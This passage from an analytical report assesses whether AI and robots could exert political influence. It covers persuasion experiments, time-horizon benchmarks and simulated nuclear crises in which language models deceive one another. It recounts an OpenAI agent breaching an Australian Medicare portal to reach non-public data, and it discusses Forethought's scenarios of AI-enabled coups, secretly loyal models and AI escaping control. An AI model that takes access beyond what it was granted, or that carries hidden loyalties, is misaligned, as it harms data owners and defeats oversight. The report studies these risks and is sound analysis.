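| Obtain machines, money and access | Owners bought the robots, and flaws or stolen passwords gave others access | Researchers |
| Coordinate them | Nobody, although company servers already connected thousands of robots | Nobody; the tests did not require robots to work together |
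| Persuade or state a demand | Nobody; the intruders of 2024 only shouted abuse | The model sent messages about deliveries but made no political demand |
| Adapt and hold on to gains | Manufacturers, by closing the flaws, sometimes slowly | The model corrected some of its own errors, and researchers did the rest |

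## AI software without a body: persuasion, planning and a breached government portal

A language model doesn't need a robot to send a message or search a government website. During 2026, researchers reported that such models persuaded people better than champion debaters, completed software tasks that take a person more than a working day, and deceived one another in simulated nuclear crises. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and the Australian government later announced plans for an AI regulator. The strategic functions seem to be appearing in software sooner than in robots, but so far they have mostly appeared one at a time, in tests where researchers supplied the other functions.

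### Persuading strangers by text

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The UK AI Security Institute and three British and American universities first released the paper in June.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or a program. A control group instead chatted with an AI model about something non-political. A persuader's effect is the difference, in points, between the final agreement of the people who talked to that persuader and that of the control group.

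| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the policy issues by vote, received pay for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but it made no statistically clear difference. No individual in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

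Speed seems to explain most of the AI's lead. The models replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models lost their lead over the coached debaters, and their checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could rarely tell which claims were false. An official whose staff check facts might be harder to persuade this way, though the researchers did not test that.

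The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and, after a conversation, could give any part of it to Save the Children. The experiment compared the AI with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Relative to the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' increase of 6.6 pence. However, participants were giving away only a pound that they had just received.

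Most of these effects had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. When the donation participants received a new £1 bonus, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on the participants' donations.

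### Why a changed opinion is not a changed government

A small average effect could still matter in a close election. Suppose, as an invented example, that a campaign persuades 5% of a country's 30 million voters to have one such conversation. That takes 1.5 million conversations of 14 minutes, or 350,000 hours of voters' attention. If the effects match those in the experiments, the average shift across the whole electorate is

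- just after the conversations: 0.05 × 12.9 = 0.65 points
- some months later: 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.10 points

The campaign would therefore have to hold the conversations shortly before the vote. It would also need people who were persuaded of a policy to vote for a party as a result, and nobody measured whether they would. The computing is cheap, but the experiments paid people to stay, and most unpaid voters would close the window. A rival party could use the same models to argue the opposite.

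Trying to persuade officials directly raises other problems. A minister who changes her mind after one conversation still needs her colleagues to agree, and the next day her advisers and a rival lobby can argue the other side, which nobody did in the experiments. The persuaders and participants were also strangers, whereas politicians often listen to people they have known for years. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the AI's lead may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already trusts.

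Researchers also told each model what to argue for. The experiments are good evidence that software can perform the sixth function, persuading or stating a demand, at least in text and for a short time. They don't test whether it can work out whom to persuade or what to persuade them of.

### What a time horizon measures

Working that out would require long-term planning. The measure most often quoted as evidence of it is the time horizon, from METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a person. It does not measure how long the model can run by itself.

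METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each model several times on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, p(t) is the model's chance of success, and b is how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is h, because p is one half when t equals h.

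Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts h at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, with a wide margin of error of 5.3 to 60.6 hours. The model's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds four times in five, was only about 70 minutes. Those two values imply that b is about 0.6, and on that curve the model would have a 90% success rate only on tasks of about 18 minutes. This matters for politics because a campaign has many stages. A plan with ten stages, each with an 80% chance of success and no chance to retry, would succeed about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰).

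In May 2026, METR added a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, and warned on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours were unreliable because its set of tasks included too few long ones. Its update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used longer and more open-ended tasks. The models kept improving quickly on some kinds of work but were weaker on tasks that required judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One task was to design new tests of AI models, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful.

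Critics also dispute how to interpret the numbers. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks of 2 minutes and of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a model can go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that OpenAI's figures on its own staff's use of AI show much slower progress on real work between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Both criticisms concern the size and speed of the progress and give little reason to doubt that it has happened.

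The larger problem for political planning is that METR's tasks have no opponents. They come with clear instructions and a program that checks the answer. A bill, by contrast, often becomes harder to pass once its opponents notice it. Political tasks also have no fixed human working time to compare with. Getting a ministry to drop a rule might take a lobbyist an afternoon or ten years, depending on who objects. A model with a time horizon of 12 hours could do much of a lobbyist's research and drafting, but that horizon is little help in predicting whether the lobbying would work.

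### Models against opponents

Games with several players are a better test of strategy. The strongest result against people dates from 2022, when Meta's program Cicero played 40 online games of Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously. Cicero combined a language model with separate planning software. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. Its opponents did not know they were negotiating with a program.

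In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne tested newer, general-purpose models in a setting closer to international politics. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 two-player games, which lasted 329 turns in total. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war.

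The models deceived one another by announcing one action and taking another. When little was at stake, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, but once a crisis reached the nuclear level, it usually went further than it had announced. GPT-5.2 lost all four games it played against the other models without a deadline, mostly because they learned to exploit its restraint. In games with a deadline, it won six of eight, sometimes by attacking late against an opponent that expected more restraint. The models also described one another fairly perceptively, although they sometimes identified a danger and then failed to allow for it in their predictions.

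The results suggest that models are less useful for coercion, since threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. The models could choose from eight concessions of different sizes, but no model ever made one, even when it was losing.

Several features of the design limit what the games can show:

- The models played only one another, so the results don't show how they would do against experienced human diplomats. Payne cites an earlier study in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.
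- There were few games. If GPT-5.2 had had an even chance in each of the four games it lost, it would still have lost all four about one time in 16.
- Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios might explain part of the change in GPT-5.2's play.
- Payne describes the deception as spontaneous, but asking for an announcement and a separate private action rather invites it.

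The game also gave each model an army, a nuclear arsenal and the office of head of state. The models did not have to obtain these things or manage a cabinet, a parliament and a public, which is where most of the difficulty of political influence lies. The games suggest that language models can perform parts of the third function (choosing an act that matters) and the seventh (adapting to opponents) once somebody has given them power and a short list of moves.

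### The breach of the Medicare portal

The Medicare breach involved a real government system. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then got past the restrictions on the Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public material. The breach happened on 18 June 2026 in the United States, which was early on 19 June in Australia.

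OpenAI said the material included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no sign that the agent accessed patient records (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". Even so, the breach may have been the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

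The breach had no political effect for almost three months because the government did not know about it. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August while reviewing old test runs. On 10 September the company emailed a public inbox for security tip-offs at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff opened the message the next day, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office heard about the breach on 19 September, and he told the public on 24 September, Australian time.

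Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He called the breach accidental and "not super sophisticated", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He agreed that it might never have been discovered if OpenAI had not sent the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government websites. It had also reported a newer incident to the New South Wales government within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

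### What the breach changed in Canberra

On 18 September, officials told their minister in a written briefing that the breach was "low impact" and had no regulatory implications. On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered because of the breach. It announced mandatory safety standards for AI developers and a regulator that could impose significant penalties, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Officials will also consider a criminal offence of failing to prevent an AI model from causing harm.

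These were mostly plans. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) says the published recommendations create no new duty to report incidents and set no starting date. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that one of them is only to "consider" mandatory reporting, and that the government did not publish the review's findings. Legislation may follow in 2027. Nobody had formally reported a crime, so the federal police had not opened an investigation.

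Some of this would probably have happened anyway. Australia had set up an AI Safety Institute and an AI office earlier in the year, and OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July had already alarmed governments. In an August survey, taken before the public knew about the Medicare breach, 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity. But the evidence for a political effect is much stronger here than for the Zaporizhzhia strike, because the government ordered the review in response to this incident and announced its plans in response to the review.

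OpenAI's conduct explains part of the reaction. Albanese complained about the delay as well as the breach, and the reaction might have been milder if OpenAI had telephoned a minister in June. As at Copenhagen airport, the size of the political response depended much more on what people feared could happen next than on the damage.

The breach had a political effect, but it was not political influence, because nobody has shown that anyone intended that effect. The agent's task was to find figures on medical spending, and it apparently broke into the portal to get them. Most of the public account of its behaviour comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in calling the breach an accident, but Services Australia also checked its own records and has not publicly contradicted the company. OpenAI, the agent's principal, did not intend an inquiry or a regulator. It told the inquiry that it would welcome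 mandatory reporting, but that does not mean it had set out to bring the rule about.

The OpenAI agent obtained access that nobody had given it and that its developer did not want it to have. This is an important difference from the earlier cases, in which people gave the drones their routes and targets and broke into the household robots. It falls under the fourth function, obtaining machines, money and access. The access had little political value because it led to statistics about health spending. An agent that got into a minister's correspondence in the same way could be far more useful to its principal. Kwon warned the inquiry that others might do deliberately what OpenAI's agent had done by accident.

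### Forecasts about swarms of AI personas

Software could also put pressure on a government by imitating its citizens. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn of swarms of AI agents that each maintain a believable online identity and work together towards a shared goal. A swarm could make a fringe opinion look popular and adjust its messages as real people responded. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues extended the warning to democracy and development in Africa in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (October 2026).

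Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. In an experiment that became public in April 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts, some with invented life stories, in a debating forum on Reddit. Their draft paper reported that these accounts changed users' minds several times as often as human commenters did. After complaints about the deception, the researchers decided not to publish the paper.

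Evidence that such personas have changed an election or a government decision is much harder to find. Older campaigns with human-run fake accounts give some reason to doubt that they would. Gregory Eady and colleagues reported in 2023 that 1% of the American Twitter users they studied accounted for 70% of exposure to Russia's fake accounts during the 2016 election. They found no measurable link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. An AI swarm might do better because, unlike those accounts, it could hold thousands of individual conversations at once, but it would still have to reach people who did not already agree with it.

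A swarm would probably have more effect where few real people take part. Suppose 1,000 personas each post 20 times a day. Their 20,000 posts would make up about 1% of a national debate with two million posts a day. If each persona sent one reply to a local consultation with 500 genuine replies, their replies would make up two-thirds of the total.

This has happened on a large scale without modern AI. In 2017 the FCC, the American communications regulator, asked the public whether to repeal its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. Broadband companies funded a campaign that submitted 8.5 million of them, and one college student who opposed repeal submitted 7.7 million. The FCC repealed the rules, as its chairman had wanted from the start,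 so the fake comments probably made little difference to the decision, though they made the genuine comments harder to find.

A successful swarm would look like ordinary public opinion, so the lack of proven effects is only weak evidence that there have been none. The forecasts describe a plausible danger, and the persuasion experiments make it more plausible than it was in 2025. But having many convincing accounts does not show that they have changed a government's policy. In the known cases, people also chose the cause and paid for the accounts.

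### Who performed the seven functions

| Function | Persuasion experiments | Simulated nuclear crises | Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move and keep operating | No body needed; researchers ran the models | No body needed; Payne ran the models | No body needed; OpenAI ran the agent |
| Recognise objects or people | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Choose an act that matters politically | Debaters chose the policy issues | Models, from a fixed list of actions | Nobody; the agent was looking for health statistics |
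| Obtain machines, money and access | Researchers, who paid people to take part | The game gave each model a state and its weapons | OpenAI supplied the computers; the agent obtained access to the portal by itself |
| Coordinate them | Researchers | Models commanded imaginary forces | Not needed for the breach |
| Persuade or state a demand | Models, more effectively than the human experts | Models, though threats rarely produced compliance | Nobody |
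| Adapt and hold on to gains | Models adapted within a conversation, but most of the effect faded | Models adapted to rivals but never conceded anything | The Australian government, by taking the portal offline and planning a regulator |

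## Coups with automated soldiers and police

In a coup, a small group illegally seizes power over a state. Killing a leader leaves the government to a successor, whereas people who stage a coup intend to govern themselves. They have needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and the coup attempt in Moscow in August 1991 failed because too few did. Some AI researchers argue that machines could one day remove this need. The machines would only have to obey someone who understands politics. They would not need to plan or persuade, as language models have begun to do in tests. As of 2026, ground robots can do parts of a soldier's job, mostly under remote control.

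### Three days in Moscow

On 18 August 1991 a group of senior officials isolated the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, at his holiday home in Crimea. The next morning state radio announced that he was ill and that an eight-man committee was running the country. Its members included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB security service, who together commanded nearly every armed unit in the Soviet Union. The committee sent about 4,000 soldiers and 350 tanks into Moscow.

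The coup committee did not arrest Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic. He climbed on to a tank outside its parliament and called for a general strike, and state television showed him doing so that evening. It had also broadcast a press conference at which the hands of the committee's nominal leader shook. Some tank crews sided with Yeltsin, several generals stalled, and officers of a KGB special unit balked at storming the parliament. By the time the defence minister ordered the troops out on 21 August, three civilians had died.

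### Why officers back the side they expect to win

If military strength decided coups, the committee should have won easily. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) gives a better explanation by treating a coup as a coordination game, in which each person does best by doing what the others do. The book draws on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* contrasts Singh's view with two older ones, that the stronger side wins or that the more popular side does. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* adds that people on the spot can hardly tell whether a coup is succeeding, and that choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous.

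A little algebra, much simpler than Singh's own models, shows what follows. Let p be the chance, in an officer's view, that the coup will succeed. Let C be the penalty for having joined a coup that fails, R the penalty for having resisted one that succeeds, and m the cost to the officer's conscience of breaking an oath. Joining is the less costly choice when

(1 − p)C + m < pR, or in other words p > (C + m) / (C + R)

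If the two penalties are equal and the officer has no scruples (m = 0), the threshold is 0.5. If m is half as large as each penalty, the threshold rises to 0.75, and if m is greater than R, the officer will never join. The officer's opinion of the government affects the threshold only through m, because one person's choice rarely decides the outcome.

Plotters therefore try to raise p. They seize the radio station and announce, without exaggerating too much, that the army supports them. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, a researcher, describes another method from Singh's book. The plotters call the senior commanders together, tell them that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait. If nobody objects, each commander concludes that the others support it. The Moscow committee controlled state television but still broadcast images of a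 frightened leader and a defiant opponent, which lowered p.

A tiny force can seize power if the rest of the army stays in barracks. Sixty soldiers removed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, according to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). The report's third example is Gabon, where about 150 soldiers overthrew the president in 1964 (the report gives 1963), but French troops restored him within days.

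The soldiers in Moscow probably did not act on expectations alone, since some officers also did not want to shoot civilians. Whether the soldiers acted from fear or conscience, the committee depended on thousands of people who could hesitate to carry out its orders.

### The argument that machines remove the check

The Forethought report, by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, concerns AI far more capable than today's. This AI would surpass top human experts in fields like weapons design and strategy, and would control robots able to replace soldiers completely. Rulers now depend on people to fight, administer and work, and those people sometimes refuse. In 1973 the American attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. A third official carried out the order, so such refusals are an imperfect check on rulers.

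In the formula, a robot soldier has no C and no R, since neither side's revenge deters it, and its m is whatever its developers built in. Its behaviour doesn't depend on what its neighbours are likely to do, so the coordination problem disappears inside the automated units. A plotter instead needs the consent of the people who write, approve and buy the software. The report lists three ways a plotter might get round them.

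The simplest route to a coup is to make the machines openly loyal to one leader. During a confrontation with a rival power, a president might insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, and officials in a hurry might not settle what the robots should do if an order is illegal. Davidson told AXRP that this route needs no brilliant AI strategist, because the strategy is obvious. The robots don't need to understand politics either. A robot that can match faces can keep everyone who is not on a list out of a building, without knowing that the building is a parliament and the people outside are its members.

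The head of an AI company might also tell obedient AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal, and that generation could pass the loyalty on until it reached the software in military robots. Researchers have trained language models to behave well until a particular cue appears, but Forethought concedes that such deception is currently basic and easy to discover. Davidson adds that a new test might expose the loyalty years later in a stored copy of the model, and that it is unclear whether one company's model could plant a loyalty in all of the hundreds of different AI systems an army would use.

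The third route is exclusive access to the most advanced AI. A few officials or executives might use it to plan a takeover, hack an army's robots, or design and build weapons in secret. Building weapons in secret is the most speculative of these. Hacking seems less unlikely after the break-ins by OpenAI's agents, though taking control of an army's robots is a very different task.

In established democracies, Davidson worries more about executive coups than military coups. In an executive coup, an elected leader removes the powers of the courts and legislature one by one, often with a legal argument for each step. He also considers a coup by an AI company plausible, but he knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its own weapons to take over a country. Arms manufacturers have had to rely on soldiers to operate their weapons.

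### What ground robots could do by 2026

To replace the troops in a coup, machines would have to guard buildings, control crowds, hold ground, and keep themselves supplied and repaired. Ukraine has the most experience with ground robots, and nearly all the evidence about them comes from its own forces, who have reason to publicise successes.

The most surprising progress has been in holding ground. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only ground robots and aerial drones. Another unit reported that a single tracked robot with a machine gun had held a position for 45 days in 2025 without soldiers beside it. But people operated it remotely, and a crew serviced and reloaded it about every two days.

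Supply is the most common job for ground robots. Ukraine's President Zelensky said in April 2026 that they had carried out more than 22,000 missions in three months, or about 240 a day. Most missions bring ammunition and food forward or carry the wounded back. Human crews still load the robots, change their batteries and repair them.

Police robots have a modest record even at guard work, which sounds like one of the easier jobs in a coup. In 2023 New York's police leased a wheeled robot to patrol the Times Square subway station, gave it human escorts, and withdrew it after a few months. It could not climb stairs, though humanoid robots could in principle use both stairs and doors. There is demand for humanoids. In 2025 the Chinese company UBTech won a contract worth 264 million yuan (about $37 million) to supply them for border crossings with Vietnam, where they were to guide travellers,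 help with patrols and move goods. The contract does not show that a humanoid can stop a determined intruder. An American company, Foundation, sent two humanoids to Ukraine for trials in early 2026, far fewer than the number of soldiers in an infantry company.

Controlling crowds is even harder for autonomous robots. Israeli forces used drones to drop tear gas on protesters at the Gaza border in 2018, and Dallas police killed a gunman with a bomb-disposal robot in 2016, but people controlled the machines in both cases. There seems to be no public record of autonomous ground robots dispersing a hostile crowd. A robot must tell a raised phone from a weapon, and people can surround it, cover its cameras or tip it over.

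Remote control preserves part of the human check on a coup, because an operator can refuse an order just as a soldier can. But it may also weaken that check, because people can't confront an operator in another city the way Muscovites did in 1991, when they climbed on the tanks and argued with the crews.

### Can drones hold a country?

Coup plotters do not have to hold a city by force if its people and the rest of the army accept the new rulers. This weakens the common objection that drones can destroy things but cannot hold territory. In 1995 the military analyst James Quinlivan suggested that controlling a hostile population takes about 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants. By that rule, the committee that attempted the 1991 Soviet coup needed 180,000 troops to control Moscow, which had about nine million people, but it sent about 2% of that number.

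80,000 Hours' *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* suggests that perhaps 10,000 obedient military drones could be enough for a coup. In a country of 30 million, that is one drone for every 3,000 people, slightly fewer per person than the soldiers the committee had in Moscow. That could be enough for the first day, but if the population resisted, Quinlivan's rule would require 600,000 soldiers or machines that could do what soldiers do, which excludes drones that can only watch or explode.

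The objection therefore applies more strongly to keeping power than to seizing it. Davidson gave AXRP the example of a military government in Ghana that returned power to civilians because discontent was so widespread. His reply is that advanced AI could also replace the discontented people, including strikers and civil servants. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. Running 600,000 of them continuously would cost about $95 billion a year at $18 an hour and about $5 billion at $1. A rich state could afford either, but nobody yet makes a humanoid that could do the work.

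### Repair crews and rival robots

Robots also depend on people to maintain them. The scenario in the Forethought report assumes machines that can do physical work, including manufacturing, so robots would eventually repair robots. This answers the objection only for a future in which such machines exist. With robots like those of 2026, an occupation could end if the repair crew stayed home for a few days.

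Partial automation would still change whom a plotter has to win over. If 100 technicians could keep 500 robots running (an invented ratio), the plotter would need the cooperation of 100 people instead of 500. Changing a battery in a depot may also feel less like taking part in a coup than pointing a rifle at a crowd does. But each technician could disable several robots, whereas one reluctant soldier could not disable a platoon.

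Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked why the plotters' opponents wouldn't use powerful AI to stop them. Davidson answered that opponents cannot load their own software onto government-owned robots. Their AI might give excellent advice, but it would have no legal authority to issue orders. He also thinks the plotters could win with only 10% of the robots secretly loyal to them, if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

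That last argument depends heavily on the 90% doing nothing. People do nothing because they are unsure who will win, but developers decide whether robots do. They could program the robots to protect the legislature whatever the odds, and then a 10% loyal to the coup's leaders would lose. Automation could make coups harder or easier, depending on what the machines do by default and who can change it.

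### Safeguards and their weak points

The main safeguard that Forethought proposes for armies is that no single person should control enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. Many junior officers could each command a small group of machines, so that a general could reach the machines only through people. This would deliberately restore the coordination problem that Singh describes. Alternatively, several officials would have to approve orders to a large force, and a court could veto them. The other proposals include:

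- buying military AI from several independent developers
- barring autonomous weapons from firing on the country's own citizens
- fitting off-switches that do not depend on the AI's judgement
- giving outside auditors access to models and training data, so that they can look for hidden loyalties
- training AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help with a coup
- sharing the strongest capabilities with legislators, auditors and other independent groups

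Some of these measures could backfire. A president who held the off-switches could disable the units most likely to defend parliament. Obeying the law is also a poor guide when the two sides disagree about what is lawful. The Moscow committee claimed that Gorbachev was ill and that the vice-president was lawfully standing in for him. A law-abiding robot would have had to find out whether Gorbachev was really ill while the plotters controlled his telephone. The report warns that AI systems will often have less context than people and be easier to fool.

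Contracts are another proposed safeguard, because a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms by itself. It can, however, try to replace a supplier that refuses to change them. In February 2026, for example, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its limits on using its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic refused, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Nobody had accused the government of planning a coup, and the dispute went to court.

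Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards. It argues, however, that many would-be plotters are probably opportunists who would attempt a coup if they already had the means, but would not spend years dismantling protections to get them. This seems reasonable for a general or an executive, but is less reassuring about an elected leader who is already removing checks for other reasons.

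### When the AI acts for itself

In all these scenarios, people lead the coup and the machines obey them. An AI system that seized power for an aim nobody had given it would need the political understanding that an obedient robot can do without. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, find the same division among experts. Some expect whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI to dominate everyone else, while others expect the AI to escape its builders' control.

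The two dangers call for partly different remedies. Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, which would help against an AI acting for itself. But it would not stop a president from attempting a coup, and a reliably obedient robot army would help such a president carry it out.

A hidden loyalty, which somebody plants in an AI on purpose, would look to an auditor much like a hidden aim that the AI developed by accident in training. Davidson expects planted loyalties to become feasible earlier, because plotters could use many AI systems to prepare a model for the tests it will face. A model with an accidental aim would have to pass unfamiliar tests without help.

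Filan suggested on AXRP that this resemblance might deter plotters. The head of an AI company who was 95% sure of a model's loyalty would run a 5% risk of handing power to the model. Davidson was not convinced, since companies may release models widely despite such doubts, but he agreed that fear of misalignment would make some plotters hesitate. OpenAI's trouble with its own agents has given careful plotters more reason to worry.

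A coup led by people could also become one led by AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong forum post about the report, argues that a plotter who relies on AI to seize power can no longer easily use people to control the AI. If the AI had a hidden aim, the commenter says, the plotter would have removed everyone able to stop it. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, describe a slower version in which fragile states worn down by war let AI take over intelligence and decision-making because they are short of people. They call this plausible but say it depends on the circumstances, and the risk could fall if people kept effective oversight.

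### Who performed the seven functions

| Function | Moscow, August 1991 | A future coup with automated forces |
|---|---|---|
| Move and keep operating | Soldiers and tank crews | Robots, with human repair crews unless machines can do repairs |
| Recognise objects or people | Soldiers | Robots |
| Choose an act that matters politically | The committee, which left Yeltsin free | The plotters, perhaps with advice from AI |
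| Obtain machines, money and access | The committee, through the offices its members held | A head of state, officers or company executives |
| Coordinate them | Commanders, several of whom stalled | Software, under the plotters' orders |
| Persuade or state a demand | The committee, unconvincingly, on television | The plotters, who would need to convince fewer people |
| Adapt and hold on to gains | Nobody; the committee gave up after three days | The plotters, unless the AI had aims of its own |

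## How analysts estimate the distance

Forethought's coup scenarios depend on machines that nobody has built yet. How urgently a government should prepare depends on how far today's machines are from performing all seven functions and how easily people could fill the gaps. Analysts estimate this distance by rating devices, tracing possible failures, testing AI models, questioning experts and logging real incidents. Each method covers only some of the functions, so analysts have to combine the results. The combined probability can vary enormously depending on whether the missing abilities would arrive separately or together.

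### Rating drones by capability and impact

Terrorism researchers have applied a capability-and-impact framework to violent extremist groups' drones. It tracks three capabilities as commercial technology improves: scale (how many drones a group can buy and use), speed (of flight and of decisions) and range (how far a drone can fly, and how far away its operator can be). It relates each one to how much harm an attack could do and how much it would surprise defenders. Falling prices and easier controls affect all three. Cheap drones that beginners can fly, for example, make it easier for a group to assemble a fleet.

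According to the researchers, extremist groups experimented with drones from the 1990s, the Islamic State group began using armed commercial drones in large numbers between 2014 and 2018, and little changed after that. Based on the framework, the researchers expected in 2025 that the war in Ukraine would set off another burst of activity.

The chart has no numerical scale, so it is hard to say what would prove it wrong. It also mostly measures the machine and its price. A group could reach the top of the chart without deciding what it wants from any government or having a way to make its promises believable. Even the forecast that attacks will increase depends on more than technology. The Islamic State group had a supply network and territory where it could practise, and groups with fewer resources lagged behind.

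### Tracing a failure step by step

In failure-mode analysis, engineers list the ways a system could fail, what each failure would cause and what might stop it. They usually score how likely and how serious each failure is. Sienicki and Sienicki use a looser version, without scores, to examine how AI could contribute to human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human influence over the future. One of their pathways runs as follows:

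1. A process involving AI becomes dangerous.
2. It has serious effects in the real world.
3. The effects spread widely.
4. Attempts to intervene fail.
5. A catastrophe affects the whole of civilisation.
6. People cannot preserve or rebuild what they need.
7. The loss becomes permanent.

Each step needs its own evidence. For instance, evidence that AI could cause severe disruption does not show that nobody could repair the damage. Blocking one step stops this pathway but may leave other pathways open.

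The result is a set of conditions without a probability. For an AI system acting by itself, Sienicki and Sienicki examine five conditions: capability, autonomy, access, persistence over time, and strategic competence, meaning the ability to cope with people who respond. As with their formula for an AI system's power, they do not require all five to be present.

They also describe a gap between what AI can do and society's capacity to control it:

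G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

The analysts acknowledge that the two quantities have no common scale, so nobody can subtract one from the other. They add that even a workable overall score could hide a failing safeguard if there were improvements elsewhere.

The Leipzig attack shows both the value of this method and how it can mislead. An analyst who drew a single chain ending in an explosion would have predicted no political effect from a bomb that failed to explode. But the failed attack still led to an investigation, an accusation against Russia and the closure of a consulate. Analysts can add such routes to their map as they think of them, but they can never list every conceivable failure. Without probabilities, a ministry cannot use the method to decide which failures justify spending.

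### Tests tied to company thresholds

Large AI companies publish rules about which abilities they test for and what they will do if a model reaches a certain level. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a level for harmful manipulation in September 2025. The company's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies this level to a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" in a way that is reasonably likely to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

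Google DeepMind (2026) describes how its researchers test manipulation on volunteers. They record each person's attitudes, then randomly assign people to one of three groups. Two groups interact with a model, with explicit steering in only one, and the third has no AI. Afterwards the researchers record attitudes again and observe people's behavior. They distinguish efficacy (whether manipulation works) from propensity (how readily the model attempts it).

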